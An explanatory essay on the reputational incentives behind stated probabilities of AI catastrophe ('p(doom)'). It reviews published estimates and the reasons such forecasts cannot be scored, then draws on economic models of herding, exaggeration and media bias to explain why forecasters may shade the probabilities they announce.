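# Reputational rewards and penalties for stating high or low probabilities of AI catastrophe

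## What takes the place of a score when someone states a probability of AI catastrophe?

Researchers, company executives and commentators regularly state a probability that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe, which may mean human extinction, a lasting loss of human control to AI systems, or mass death. People in the industry call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Publicly stated figures range from zero to more than one half. A warner gives a figure that is high by the audience's standards, while a reassurer gives a low one or calls the risk negligible.

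Weather forecasters and their audiences learn within a day how good a numerical forecast was, but nobody learns how good a p(doom) was in time to act on it. People who state one still receive credibility, attention, money and career standing, long before any outcome is known.

### How a score makes honesty pay

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A common way to grade one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

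Now suppose she believes 0.7. If she announces 0.9, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, where lower is better. If she announces 0.7, it is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A more cautious 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes p and announces q has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which she can't change. The second is the added penalty for announcing something other than her belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it is harsher because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

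### Why the score comes too late for extinction

A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of driving humanity extinct by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives, and then not until 2101, when most of the people now arguing about it will be dead.

Humanity's survival would be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. A forecaster who said 10% would score 0.01 and a rival who said 0.1% would score 0.000001, where lower is better, so the rival would win by about a hundredth of a point. But even if the risk really were 10%, humanity would survive nine times in ten. Extinction would not refute the 10% estimate either, since the estimate allowed for it. Testing a forecaster's 10% estimates requires many of them. If rain forecasts are accurate, for example, about ten of every hundred days given a 10% chance of rain should be wet. Human extinction offers one trial at most, and a single trial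 can plainly refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

A shorter deadline helps only somewhat. An estimate for the next ten years can be checked around 2036, when most forecasters will still be working, but the decisions it is meant to inform will already have been made.

### The range of current estimates

The most disputed figure of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In early September, he backed a colleague who had just publicly resigned, writing that AI could kill all humans and adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported. The figure is his own, not Anthropic's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted.

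A month later, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher probability in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% and wrote that human choices over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

The research group AI Impacts ran the latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median answer was a 10% chance of extinction or a lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the mean was 18%. While 1,489 people answered that question, only about a tenth of those AI Impacts approached responded to the survey, so the sample may be more or less worried than AI researchers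 in general. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces figures showing that a quarter of the answers were at 1% or below and a quarter were at 25% or above.

Superforecasters, generalists whom organisers picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, are at the low end. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive (Astral Codex Ten, *The extinction tournament*). The technology commentator Prakash Narayanan went lower, telling the podcaster Liron Shapira in a debate that his figure for 2050 was "literally zero" (Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*).

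| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none given | about 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | within ten years | above 10% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | extinction or lasting severe disempowerment | none reported | median 10%, mean 18% |
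| AI experts, 2022 tournament | late 2022 | extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | late 2022 | extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Prakash Narayanan | 2026 | "doom" | 2050 | zero |

Part of the spread between the rows comes from people answering different questions. The science educator Justin Helps gave 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100 in a single conversation (Shapira, in *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*), so he could seem moderate or extreme depending on which figure a journalist quotes. Prakash Narayanan gave zero, but he also gave a 5% chance that a silicon substrate will have replaced every human body by 2050, which many people would count as doom.

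The answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Researchers were also asked when machines would outdo humans at every task. Those who had to name a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who had to name a chance for a given year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

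The terms of a forecast can also change when others repeat it. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later describes AI destroying humanity "by 2030", and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same mistake in its headline. Both keep the 10% but move the deadline about six years earlier.

### The objection that the numbers rest on no special knowledge

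Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the fullest case against such probabilities in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start with three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. She can count past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes. She can calculate from a model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large one, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government. If she can do neither, she can offer her judgement and ask the sceptic to trust it because of her track record.

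Narayanan and Kapoor observe that estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the AI expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, while the estimate from the superforecaster at the 25th was at least a hundred times lower, too close to zero to be visible on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written rationales and found ordinary speculation. They conclude that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

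They argue that relying on a forecaster's track record fails too, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so F is the better forecaster. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% certain that F will have the better Brier score. G's floor affects only one question in a hundred, and there it changes the expected score by at most 0.0001, much less than the variation from luck. The number is so large largely because the question sets are separate. If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and a similar calculation gives something nearer a hundred thousand. Few forecasters will ever answer that many, so an ordinary record still cannot expose someone who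 says 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the essay, which they list among their foundational pieces in *At a glance*, an index of their newsletter. Others have reached the same conclusion with shorter arguments. Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND told the L.A. Times (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that the forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", since each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

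In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that probabilities are useful even for rare, long-run events, and that they let the public track who keeps being right about AI progress. The point about tracking holds for AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI milestones, but it does not extend to catastrophe itself.

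Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, then advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably raise the risk. In the comments under their essay, on what was then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that. If the uncertainty is as deep as they say, it undercuts confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. A note in the essay gives an answer of sorts, that whoever wants the state to limit people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That principle tells a reader who must justify a policy but nothing about the size of the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* puts the burden on the other side. It argues that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that the stakes are high enough to justify caution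 without a more precise estimate. Irving also disclaims precision, and offers his 50% as a sign that the basic disputes are unresolved.

So the objection works against anyone who reads 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't support 0.38% or zero. The philosopher Carissa Véliz overlooks this in a passage quoted by The Irish Times, where she writes that the predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless", yet the superforecasters are "probably closer". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) takes a middle position that seems sounder. It accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence there is, and adds that analysts can record uncertainty in ways other than a single probability.

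### Credibility, attention, money and career standing

The public, reporters, officials and fellow researchers judge the speaker's credibility when they hear the number. Part of that credibility comes from using a number at all. Shendruk remarks that "10%" sounds scientific, as if the speaker knew something the rest of us don't. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks most people who hear it from an alignment lead take it for an expert estimate. Neither tested this on an audience. The effect also need not favor high probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her figure was only 15%.

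Platforms, editors and readers give attention, and they gave a great deal of it in September 2026. One post by Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Hubinger was backing, had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it about two days later.

Financial rewards come less directly, through investors, employers, donors and subscribers. Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour incumbents. Its reporters respond that dozens of insiders have sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. That suggests the fear is sincere, but a sincere belief can still be profitable. In the interviews that Smartmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. People who say the risk is low while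 working for a company that sells AI deserve the same suspicion.

Employers, colleagues and professional circles confer career standing, and some may reward high estimates while others reward low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks the habit with an imagined roll-call ("I'm an under 10% guy"). Coxon, however, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words to the press to sound sensible, and voice more fear in private. If both accounts are right, the same person has a reason to give a high probability among colleagues and a low one in an interview.

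The most important difference between all four and the Brier score is that they apply before the outcome is known. If a reward depends only on the number a person states, the same number brings the largest reward whether the speaker believes 1% or 40%. Only someone who already believes that number can get the largest reward by being honest. People can still state what they believe out of conscience, or because listeners examine the reasons behind a figure, but the reward itself doesn't encourage them to.

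Listeners seldom reward the number alone. They may be responding to the argument behind it or to the speaker's position, and events in September 2026 allow a rough comparison. A figure of around 10% was already familiar. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives medians of 5 to 10% for the 2023 survey, depending on the wording, and remarks that researchers' fears had never been a secret. The same figure made headlines when it came from the head of alignment science at a leading laboratory. It also followed a run of alarming incidents over the summer, so the speaker's position cannot explain all of the attention. Still, Axios' reporters gave position as their reason, saying that insiders see models the public has not seen and that it would be reckless to ignore them. Coxon's post, which drew 24.1 million views, did not state a probability.

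Irving's essay shows how hard it is for a speaker to choose which of these is rewarded. He gives reasons for his estimate, starting with the capabilities an AI system would need in order to kill everyone, and he asks readers not to let difficult disputes delay action. TIME's editors chose the line containing the 50% figure as the summary shown with the link. His warning that he claims no precision comes in the essay's next paragraph.

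## When the outcome will be known, does reputation push forecasters towards the crowd or away from it?

Economists have mostly studied an easier case than AI catastrophe, that of people who forecast growth, interest rates or company earnings for a living and whose clients soon learn who was right. Keane and Runkle argued in 1998 that analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy, so researchers can treat published forecasts as what the analysts really expect. Croushore had suggested in 1997 that some forecasters shade towards the consensus to avoid bad publicity when they are wrong, while others make unusually bold forecasts to stand out. Moving a forecast towards what others say or already believe is called herding, and moving it further away from them than one's own information supports is called exaggeration.

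Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that forecasters who care only about seeming accurate can move either towards the crowd or away from it, depending on how their audience rewards them.

### A forecaster who wants to look well informed

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. This shared expectation is the prior. One forecaster also has private evidence, her signal, which points to 4%. The signal is as reliable as the prior, so she should weight them equally, and her honest forecast is 3%.

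At the end of the year her clients know her forecast and actual growth. They use the two to judge how good her private evidence was, because they would be paying for good evidence in future. They never see her signal, but they can work it out if they believe she forecasts honestly. Her forecast of 3% is halfway between 2% and 4%, so her signal must have been 4%. The closer that 4% is to actual growth, the more talented they think she is.

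But she herself expects growth of 3%, not 4%, so on average she would look best if her clients thought her signal had been 3%. They would infer that from a forecast of 2.5%, halfway between 2% and 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%.

After she combines her prior and signal, her remaining uncertainty about growth has a variance of 0.5. If she forecasts honestly, the expected squared gap between the signal her clients infer and actual growth is 0.5 + (4 − 3)² = 1.5. She gains by forecasting 2.5%, which reduces that gap to 0.5, but her forecast becomes less accurate, with its expected squared error rising from 0.5 to 0.75. In general, where an honest forecaster gives her signal a weight of w, a forecaster who shades her forecast this way gives it a weight of w².

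Shading the forecast helps her reputation because the clients use it to judge her talent. If they committed in advance to grading her only on the size of her error, much as the Brier score does, she would do best by saying 3%. Without that commitment, they have good reason to consider more than the error, since a lucky guess can be as close as a well-founded forecast.

Economists call this setting reputational cheap talk, because the statement is free to make and the speaker wants only to seem well informed. In a companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute the caution to a fear that the audience will blame an extreme prediction on noisy evidence.

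### An audience that sees through the shading gets vaguer forecasts

Clients who know about the shading will try to undo it. They infer a 4% signal from a forecast of 2.5%, so the shading gains the forecaster nothing. She still wants them to infer 3%, so she must say 2.25%, and once they expect that, 2.125%. She shades further each time they correct for it, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this process never settles at a point where clients can recover her exact signal.

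A cruder forecast can still be honest. Suppose the forecaster says only whether growth will be above or below 2%. With a signal of 4%, she thinks "above" is more likely to prove right, so she has no reason to lie. But a forecaster with a signal of 2.1% will also say "above", and clients cannot tell the two apart. They have to treat "above" as the average of all the forecasts it could stand for, which is about 2.56% in this example.

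Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, derive a similar result for a signal that varies continuously in strength. The expert ends up with at most two different messages, so she can convey which way her evidence points but not how strongly. These vague forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average, but they lose detail that even a clever client cannot recover.

When the audience holds a strong prior, an expert may withhold evidence against it. Take a yes-or-no question and an expert whose evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Under Ottaviani and Sørensen's condition, she answers honestly only if the audience's prior is between 30% and 70%. Suppose the audience gives the event a 10% chance and her evidence points to it happening. Her own probability rises to about 21%. "No" is still more likely to be right, so if the audience would believe either answer, she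 says no. The audience never learns of evidence that would have doubled its estimate. In the same way, she would withhold evidence for safety from an audience that was 90% sure of disaster.

### A contest that rewards only the closest forecast

The Wall Street Journal ran a forecasting survey twice a year and usually rewarded the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. Readers remember who came first more easily than how large everyone's errors were. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest with very many entrants, in which those closest to the outcome share the prize.

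The forecaster with the 4% signal now has to consider how many others would share the prize with her. If her rivals are honest, their forecasts cluster around the prior of 2%, because each gives the prior half the weight. Many of them will therefore be right if growth is near 2%, but very few will be if it is 4%.

If a forecaster announces 4% instead of 3%, her chance of being exactly right falls to 37% of what it was. But the number of rivals who would also be right falls further, to 22% of what it was, so her expected winnings rise by about 65%, and 4% is her best choice. Against honest rivals, a forecaster does best by ignoring the prior and announcing her raw signal.

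Her rivals can reason the same way. If they all announced their raw signals, correct forecasts would be equally crowded whatever growth turned out to be, and she would do best by going back to 3%. The stable point is in between, where everyone gives the signal a weight of about 0.62 rather than 0.5 and she forecasts 3.24%.

This exaggeration is less damaging than the vagueness of the reputational model because a reader who knows the rules of the contest can convert 3.24% back into a signal of 4% and then into an honest forecast of 3%, though a reader who takes it at face value will be misled.

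Forecasters in the contest can disagree widely even when none of them has private evidence. Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied this case in 1999, assuming that all forecasters share the same public information. In equilibrium with very many entrants, the distribution of forecasts matches the shared prior distribution of outcomes. A few people predict a boom and a few a slump because hardly anyone else does, and whoever turns out to be right will look prescient. Wide disagreement among forecasters therefore doesn't prove that any of them has private evidence.

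### Sharing the blame, and growing bolder or more cautious with age

In the contest everyone forecasts at once, but public figures usually speak one after another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed how deciding in sequence can lead managers to copy each other and ignore substantive information of their own. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment that will succeed or fail. Each manager is smart or dumb, and nobody knows which, not even the managers. Smart managers get useful evidence, while dumb ones get noise.

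Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because the same surprises mislead them. If two managers both invest and lose, observers can blame a surprise that would have fooled anyone. If the managers disagree, observers suspect that at least one was relying on noise. So the second manager copies the first even when his own evidence favours the opposite choice. This is the logic of Keynes's remark that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally.

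Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2000 comment on the paper shows that herding usually doesn't require these shared mistakes, though Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of success, the first manager gets good news and invests, and the second gets equally reliable bad news. The two pieces of news cancel, so the second manager still puts the chance of success at 55%. Investing gives him the best chance of being right, so he follows. He would be indifferent only at a prior of exactly 50%, the case in which Scharfstein and Stein needed shared mistakes to make him follow. With a long enough line of managers, herding is certain to start.

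People sometimes copy each other for reasons unrelated to reputation. Someone investing her own money may follow others because she can learn from their choices. Economists call this statistical herding, and it can look the same as copying to protect one's reputation. A commentator who moves to 10% after reading that many researchers say 10% may be protecting his reputation or may have learned something.

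Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of decisions about one project and wants to be seen as a fast learner. Early on, he exaggerates his own information, because someone with good evidence would change his decisions a lot in response to it. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change course when new information arrives, because a large change would suggest that his earlier judgements were poor. If public forecasters behaved the same way, they would state a bold first probability and then defend it for too long.

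Observers in that model never see how the project turns out. When observers do see the outcome, the effect of reputation depends largely on whether forecasters know how good they are. The woman who shaded to 2.5% knew no more about her own talent than her clients did. A colleague who knows that his evidence is three times as reliable as the prior would honestly forecast 3.5% from the same 4% signal. More able people have more extreme views on average, so a forecaster can seem able by stating extreme views. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that a concern for accuracy makes people conservative if they do not know their own ability, but pushes them to exaggerate if they know it well enough. They add that this could make young forecasters cautious and older ones bold, the reverse of the pattern that Prendergast and Stole describe.

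### What professional forecasters do

According to Ottaviani and Sørensen's review, Lamont found in 2002 that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus, and Chevalier and Ellison found in 1999 that older mutual fund managers follow bolder strategies. The results of both field studies could arise because people learn their own ability over a career, or because older people have less to fear from a mistake. Comparing age groups cannot distinguish between these explanations.

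Timing also complicates the comparison. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that older stock analysts are less accurate, which they attributed to older analysts publishing earlier. Someone who makes a forecast before the relevant news is available will often end up far from the eventual consensus without having exaggerated.

A more direct test is whether forecasters' errors are related to their forecasts. An honest forecaster's errors should not be, because if her high forecasts were regularly too high, she would have lowered them. When forecasters exaggerate, outcomes are on average closer to the prior than they predicted. In the growth example, the contestant who says 3.24% should expect 3%, so her forecast is 0.24 points too high on average. The forecast of the one who shades to 2.5% is half a point too low.

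Most studies find that forecasters exaggerate their differences from the crowd. Batchelor and Dua, for example, reported in 1992 that forecasters gave too little weight to forecasts others had already published. Keane and Runkle disputed the statistics behind such findings. One unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices, can throw off every forecaster in the same year. A hundred wrong forecasts may then be little more evidence than one, and researchers who treat them as independent could mistake chance for bias.

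Later studies by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and Kutsoati allowed for these shared errors and for what was publicly known when each forecast came out, and still found exaggeration in stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Bernhardt and Kutsoati also found that analysts who publish late tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their own information. Ottaviani and Sørensen regard these results as clear evidence against herding among analysts. The cause is less clear, since analysts might be competing for first place or, as Zitzewitz suggests, showing off an ability they know they have.

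Some of what journalists call herding is honest forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen plot the growth forecasts that Business Week collected each year from 1972 to 2004, and the forecasts vary less than actual growth did. Honest forecasters would produce the same pattern. The woman with the 4% signal, for example, honestly forecasts 3% because she knows her signal may be wrong.

Anonymity does not guarantee honest forecasts either. The organisers of some economic surveys keep names out of the results so that participants can say what they think. In 1997, Stark examined one of these surveys, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and concluded that its participants faced much the same incentives as forecasters whose names are published.

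### A laboratory test with two-coloured balls

Field researchers can't see what a forecaster privately knew, so they have to infer dishonesty from errors. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022; published in Management Science in 2023), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they supplied the private information themselves. They recruited 94 people for the main game at Bocconi University in Milan and gave each a fixed role as reporter or evaluator.

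Each ball in the game has a coloured shell and a hidden core, either of which can be blue or orange. The shell always matches the core in the informative urn, while its colour is independent of the core's in the uninformative urn. A computer draws a ball from one urn or the other with equal probability. The reporter sees only the shell and reports a colour to the evaluator, who also sees the core and estimates the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns more the higher her estimate is, and she earns more the more accurate it is. A reporter who sees blue must report blue, but one who sees orange may report either colour.

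The experimenters varied how common blue cores were. In one version, six of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores. Across the two urns, nine balls had orange shells, and six of those had orange cores, so a reporter who sees orange should expect an orange core and can gain by saying so. In the other version, eight of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores. Seven balls had orange shells, but only three of those had orange cores. A reporter who sees orange should therefore still expect a blue core, and the theory predicts that they will lie.

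| | Six blue cores in ten | Eight blue cores in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters choosing to tell the truth | 49% | 37% |
| Average estimate after "blue" and a blue core | 54% | 56% |
| Estimate that reporters' real behaviour justified | 57% | 55% |
| Average estimate after "blue" and an orange core | 35% | 30% |
| Estimate that reporters' real behaviour justified | 40% | 44% |

As predicted, reporters lied more when the prior was stronger. In an earlier version of the paper, Ottaviani, Meloso and Nunnari (2018) also report that many people told the truth even when it put them at a disadvantage, which standard theory had not predicted. With eight blue cores in ten, honest reporters could expect an estimate about ten percentage points lower than liars could, yet 37% of choices were honest. About 30% of reporters were mostly truthful in both versions of the experiment, which the experimenters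 think may reflect a dislike of lying. Another 41% mostly lied in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

Evaluators were also surprisingly harsh towards wrong reports. With eight blue cores in ten, they should have known that many "blue" reports were lies and therefore revealed little about the reporter's information. They should have given a wrong "blue" report an estimate of about 44%, but they gave it 30%. They seem to have assumed that accurate reports were honest and inaccurate ones were lies. This mistake reduced the reward for lying, but not enough to make honesty the better strategy.

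The published version puts more weight on how often reporters lied, which was about half the time even with six blue cores in ten, where honesty can be a stable outcome. Meloso and colleagues tested whether distrust was to blame by having 47 new participants report to a computer programmed to believe every report. Truth-telling rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, with six blue cores in ten, but did not rise with eight in ten. Another 48 participants faced a computer that started out undecided and learned from experience, and they behaved no differently from those facing people. So reporters are more honest when the outcome is harder to predict, but they also need an audience that expects honesty.

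In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the matter is more uncertain and to discount them when the answer already seems clear. That is reasonable advice for a business with good data of its own. It would be risky for an audience whose confidence is unfounded, because experts have the same reason to keep quiet whether or not the audience's confidence is justified.

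### Which of these pressures apply to AI commentators

None of these studies included people who forecast AI, so the models can only suggest what to expect. They apply most directly to questions that will resolve while the forecaster still has a reputation to lose, such as whether by the end of next year AI systems will be able to do a month of programming work unaided.

Whether reputation pushes forecasters towards the crowd depends largely on who is rewarding them. Competing for attention is rather like entering the Wall Street Journal's contest, because people remember whoever was right when almost nobody else was. Moderate forecasts do especially badly in a contest on a yes-or-no question. Suppose five commentators give a milestone chances of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The closest forecast will be 50% if the milestone is reached and 2% if it isn't, so the commentator who said 10% cannot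 win, even if the evidence supported exactly that. Employers and close colleagues are more like the clients in the reputational model, because they want to know how good someone's judgement is and can ask about it. A commentator has more reason to be cautious with them, at least while he is unsure of his own ability.

Insiders are the most likely to feel free to depart from the consensus, because they have seen models the public has not. A lab employee who knows his evidence is good can show it by giving a forecast far from what outsiders believe, and he may be tempted to go further than the evidence warrants. An insider who finds the models disappointing may be tempted to exaggerate too.

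The crowd is also harder to identify for AI forecasts than for growth forecasts, which have a published consensus. AI commentators face several audiences with different priors, so a forecast that counts as herding in an AI laboratory may count as exaggeration among economists. Agreement within a group is also weak evidence, since most people state their forecasts after reading other people's.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also leave out forecasters who want to influence what their audience does. Many AI commentators want this. A campaigner for regulation and an executive with a product to sell may both care more about the resulting policy than about seeming accurate, which can push their stated probabilities up or down regardless of what the crowd thinks. The main models also assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome, whereas people who warn of disaster usually hope to prevent it.

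Every model in which forecasters are rewarded for accuracy requires an outcome to compare with the forecast. Predictions about AI milestones will eventually have one, but stated probabilities of extinction will not.

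## What changes when the outcome may never be known?

An audience that will never see the outcome can judge an expert's report only by comparing it with what it already thought. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models this effect on news organisations. In the model, readers want only the truth and publishers want only a reputation for accuracy that will bring in future sales, yet publishers still slant the news towards their readers' opinions. Someone who thinks cold fusion very unlikely, and then reads that scientists have achieved it, will reasonably suspect the newspaper of poor sources or poor judgement. A publisher who foresees this may drop the story even if he believes it.

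### How agreement comes to look like competence

The same reasoning applies to experts on a danger. Suppose half of them are good and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 60% of the time. Each expert either warns that the danger is real or says it isn't, and the audience cannot tell which experts are good.

For example, an audience that gives the danger a 10% chance expects good experts to warn 10% of the time, because they warn only when the danger is real. It expects ordinary experts to warn 42% of the time, because they spot 60% of real dangers (0.1 × 0.6 = 6%) and raise false alarms in 40% of safe cases (0.9 × 0.4 = 36%). Most warnings should therefore come from ordinary experts, so the audience responds to a warning by lowering its belief that the speaker is good from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.42), or about 19%. A reassuring report raises that belief to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.58),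 or about 61%.

If an audience thinks the danger is 80% likely, its belief that the expert is good rises to about 59% after a warning and falls to about 31% after reassurance.

Psychologists have often found that people rate evidence more highly when it agrees with them. Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 that people judged studies of the death penalty "better done" when the results supported their own view, and Koehler found in 1993 that scientists also rate experiments by whether the results fit their beliefs. Readers usually take such findings as proof of bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a perfectly rational person who was unsure of a study's quality would do the same, so neither audience is necessarily being stubborn.

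An ordinary expert who wants the doubtful audience to think she is good has a reason to hide evidence of danger. She can't hide all of it, because if ordinary experts never warned, anyone who did warn would have to be good. In equilibrium, ordinary experts warn 10% of the time, which is as often as the audience expects good experts to warn. To warn that rarely, they must suppress about three quarters of the evidence of danger they find. Their reports then reveal nothing about who is good, so hiding evidence no longer improves anyone's reputation, but the audience still loses that evidence.

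### Experts who choose different audiences drift apart

Suppose ordinary experts with equally good evidence address one audience or the other, and have adjusted to it in this way.

| | Audience that starts at 10% | Audience that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that an expert is good after a warning, if all report honestly | 19% | 59% |
| The same after reassurance | 61% | 31% |
| How often ordinary experts warn once they have adjusted, if the danger is real | 14% | 82% |
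| The same if there is no danger | 10% | 73% |

The choice of audience affects what these experts say far more than the danger does. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume in their proofs that audiences are less certain than these two, so an ordinary source could still change their minds, but the updating works the same way.

They also show that a split market can sustain itself. Each group of readers prefers the outlet that leans its way, because that outlet distorts only the kind of evidence the group thinks is rare. But the split isn't inevitable. An outlet whose readers are evenly divided between the two camps does best by reporting honestly, since slanting would lose it as much with one half as it gained with the other. If the same holds for individuals, what people say to a mixed audience deserves somewhat more trust than what they say at a safety workshop or an investor meeting.

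The model's main remedy is for the audience to learn the truth afterwards, and in the example this would have to happen often. An ordinary expert starts at even odds, finds evidence of danger and faces the doubtful audience. If the truth stays hidden, reassuring the audience leaves her credibility 42 points higher than warning it would. If the truth comes out, reassuring leaves her credibility 12.5 points lower on average, because she is more likely to be wrong. Honestly reporting the danger becomes the better choice for her credibility only when the audience has at least a 77% chance of learning the truth.

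Gentzkow and Shapiro collected evidence that feedback limits slant. Weather forecasters, for example, give probabilities that match how often it rains. From 1994 to 2000, the New York Times' sports editors picked one local football team, the Giants, more often than average, but picked the other, the Jets, less often. Financial analysts are more optimistic about companies with volatile earnings, where a biased forecast is harder to detect. Lim, who reported that pattern in 2001, thought the analysts were flattering companies to get information from them. The evidence fits the model but doesn't rule out explanations like Lim's. In each of these cases, the outcome eventually became known.

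Competition helps too, because a rival can expose a false report. But the rivals in the model learn the truth before they publish, which nobody can do about a future extinction. Outlets that share one owner and one reputation all confirm the first report, however many there are. Several warnings or reassurances from people who share an employer may likewise be little more informative than one.

### Scoring forecasts only in worlds that survive

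Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that people are equally likely to learn the truth whether it is good or bad. But if the question is whether humanity will go extinct, people can only learn that it survived. Those who warned of extinction may then lose credibility, whereas nobody would be left to blame those who wrongly dismissed the risk.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of human extinction is p and announces q, and her Brier score will be computed only if humanity survives. She gives survival a probability of 1 − p, and in that case her score is q². Her expected loss is therefore (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 for every p below 1. A full Brier score would add p(1 − q)², the expected penalty for having been too reassuring, but after extinction nobody would be left to compute that term.

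If a Brier score can be applied only when no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is 40% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for saying so and none for saying zero. If both outcomes could be scored, her expected penalty would be 0.24 for saying 40% and 0.4 for saying zero. A forecaster who believes 1% also does best by saying zero, but her expected penalty for saying 1% is only about 0.0001, so she has much less reason to understate her belief. Zero is also the best forecast under the logarithmic score, because nobody would be alive to impose its infinite penalty on a forecast of zero.

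Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a manager who wants to know the probability that his firm will go bankrupt next quarter and offers to pay for accuracy when the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm would pay nothing, so the person he asks has a strong incentive to say zero whatever she believes. Lehmann sees the same problem with global catastrophes, since a reward due after a catastrophic pandemic will hardly interest an expert on pandemics.

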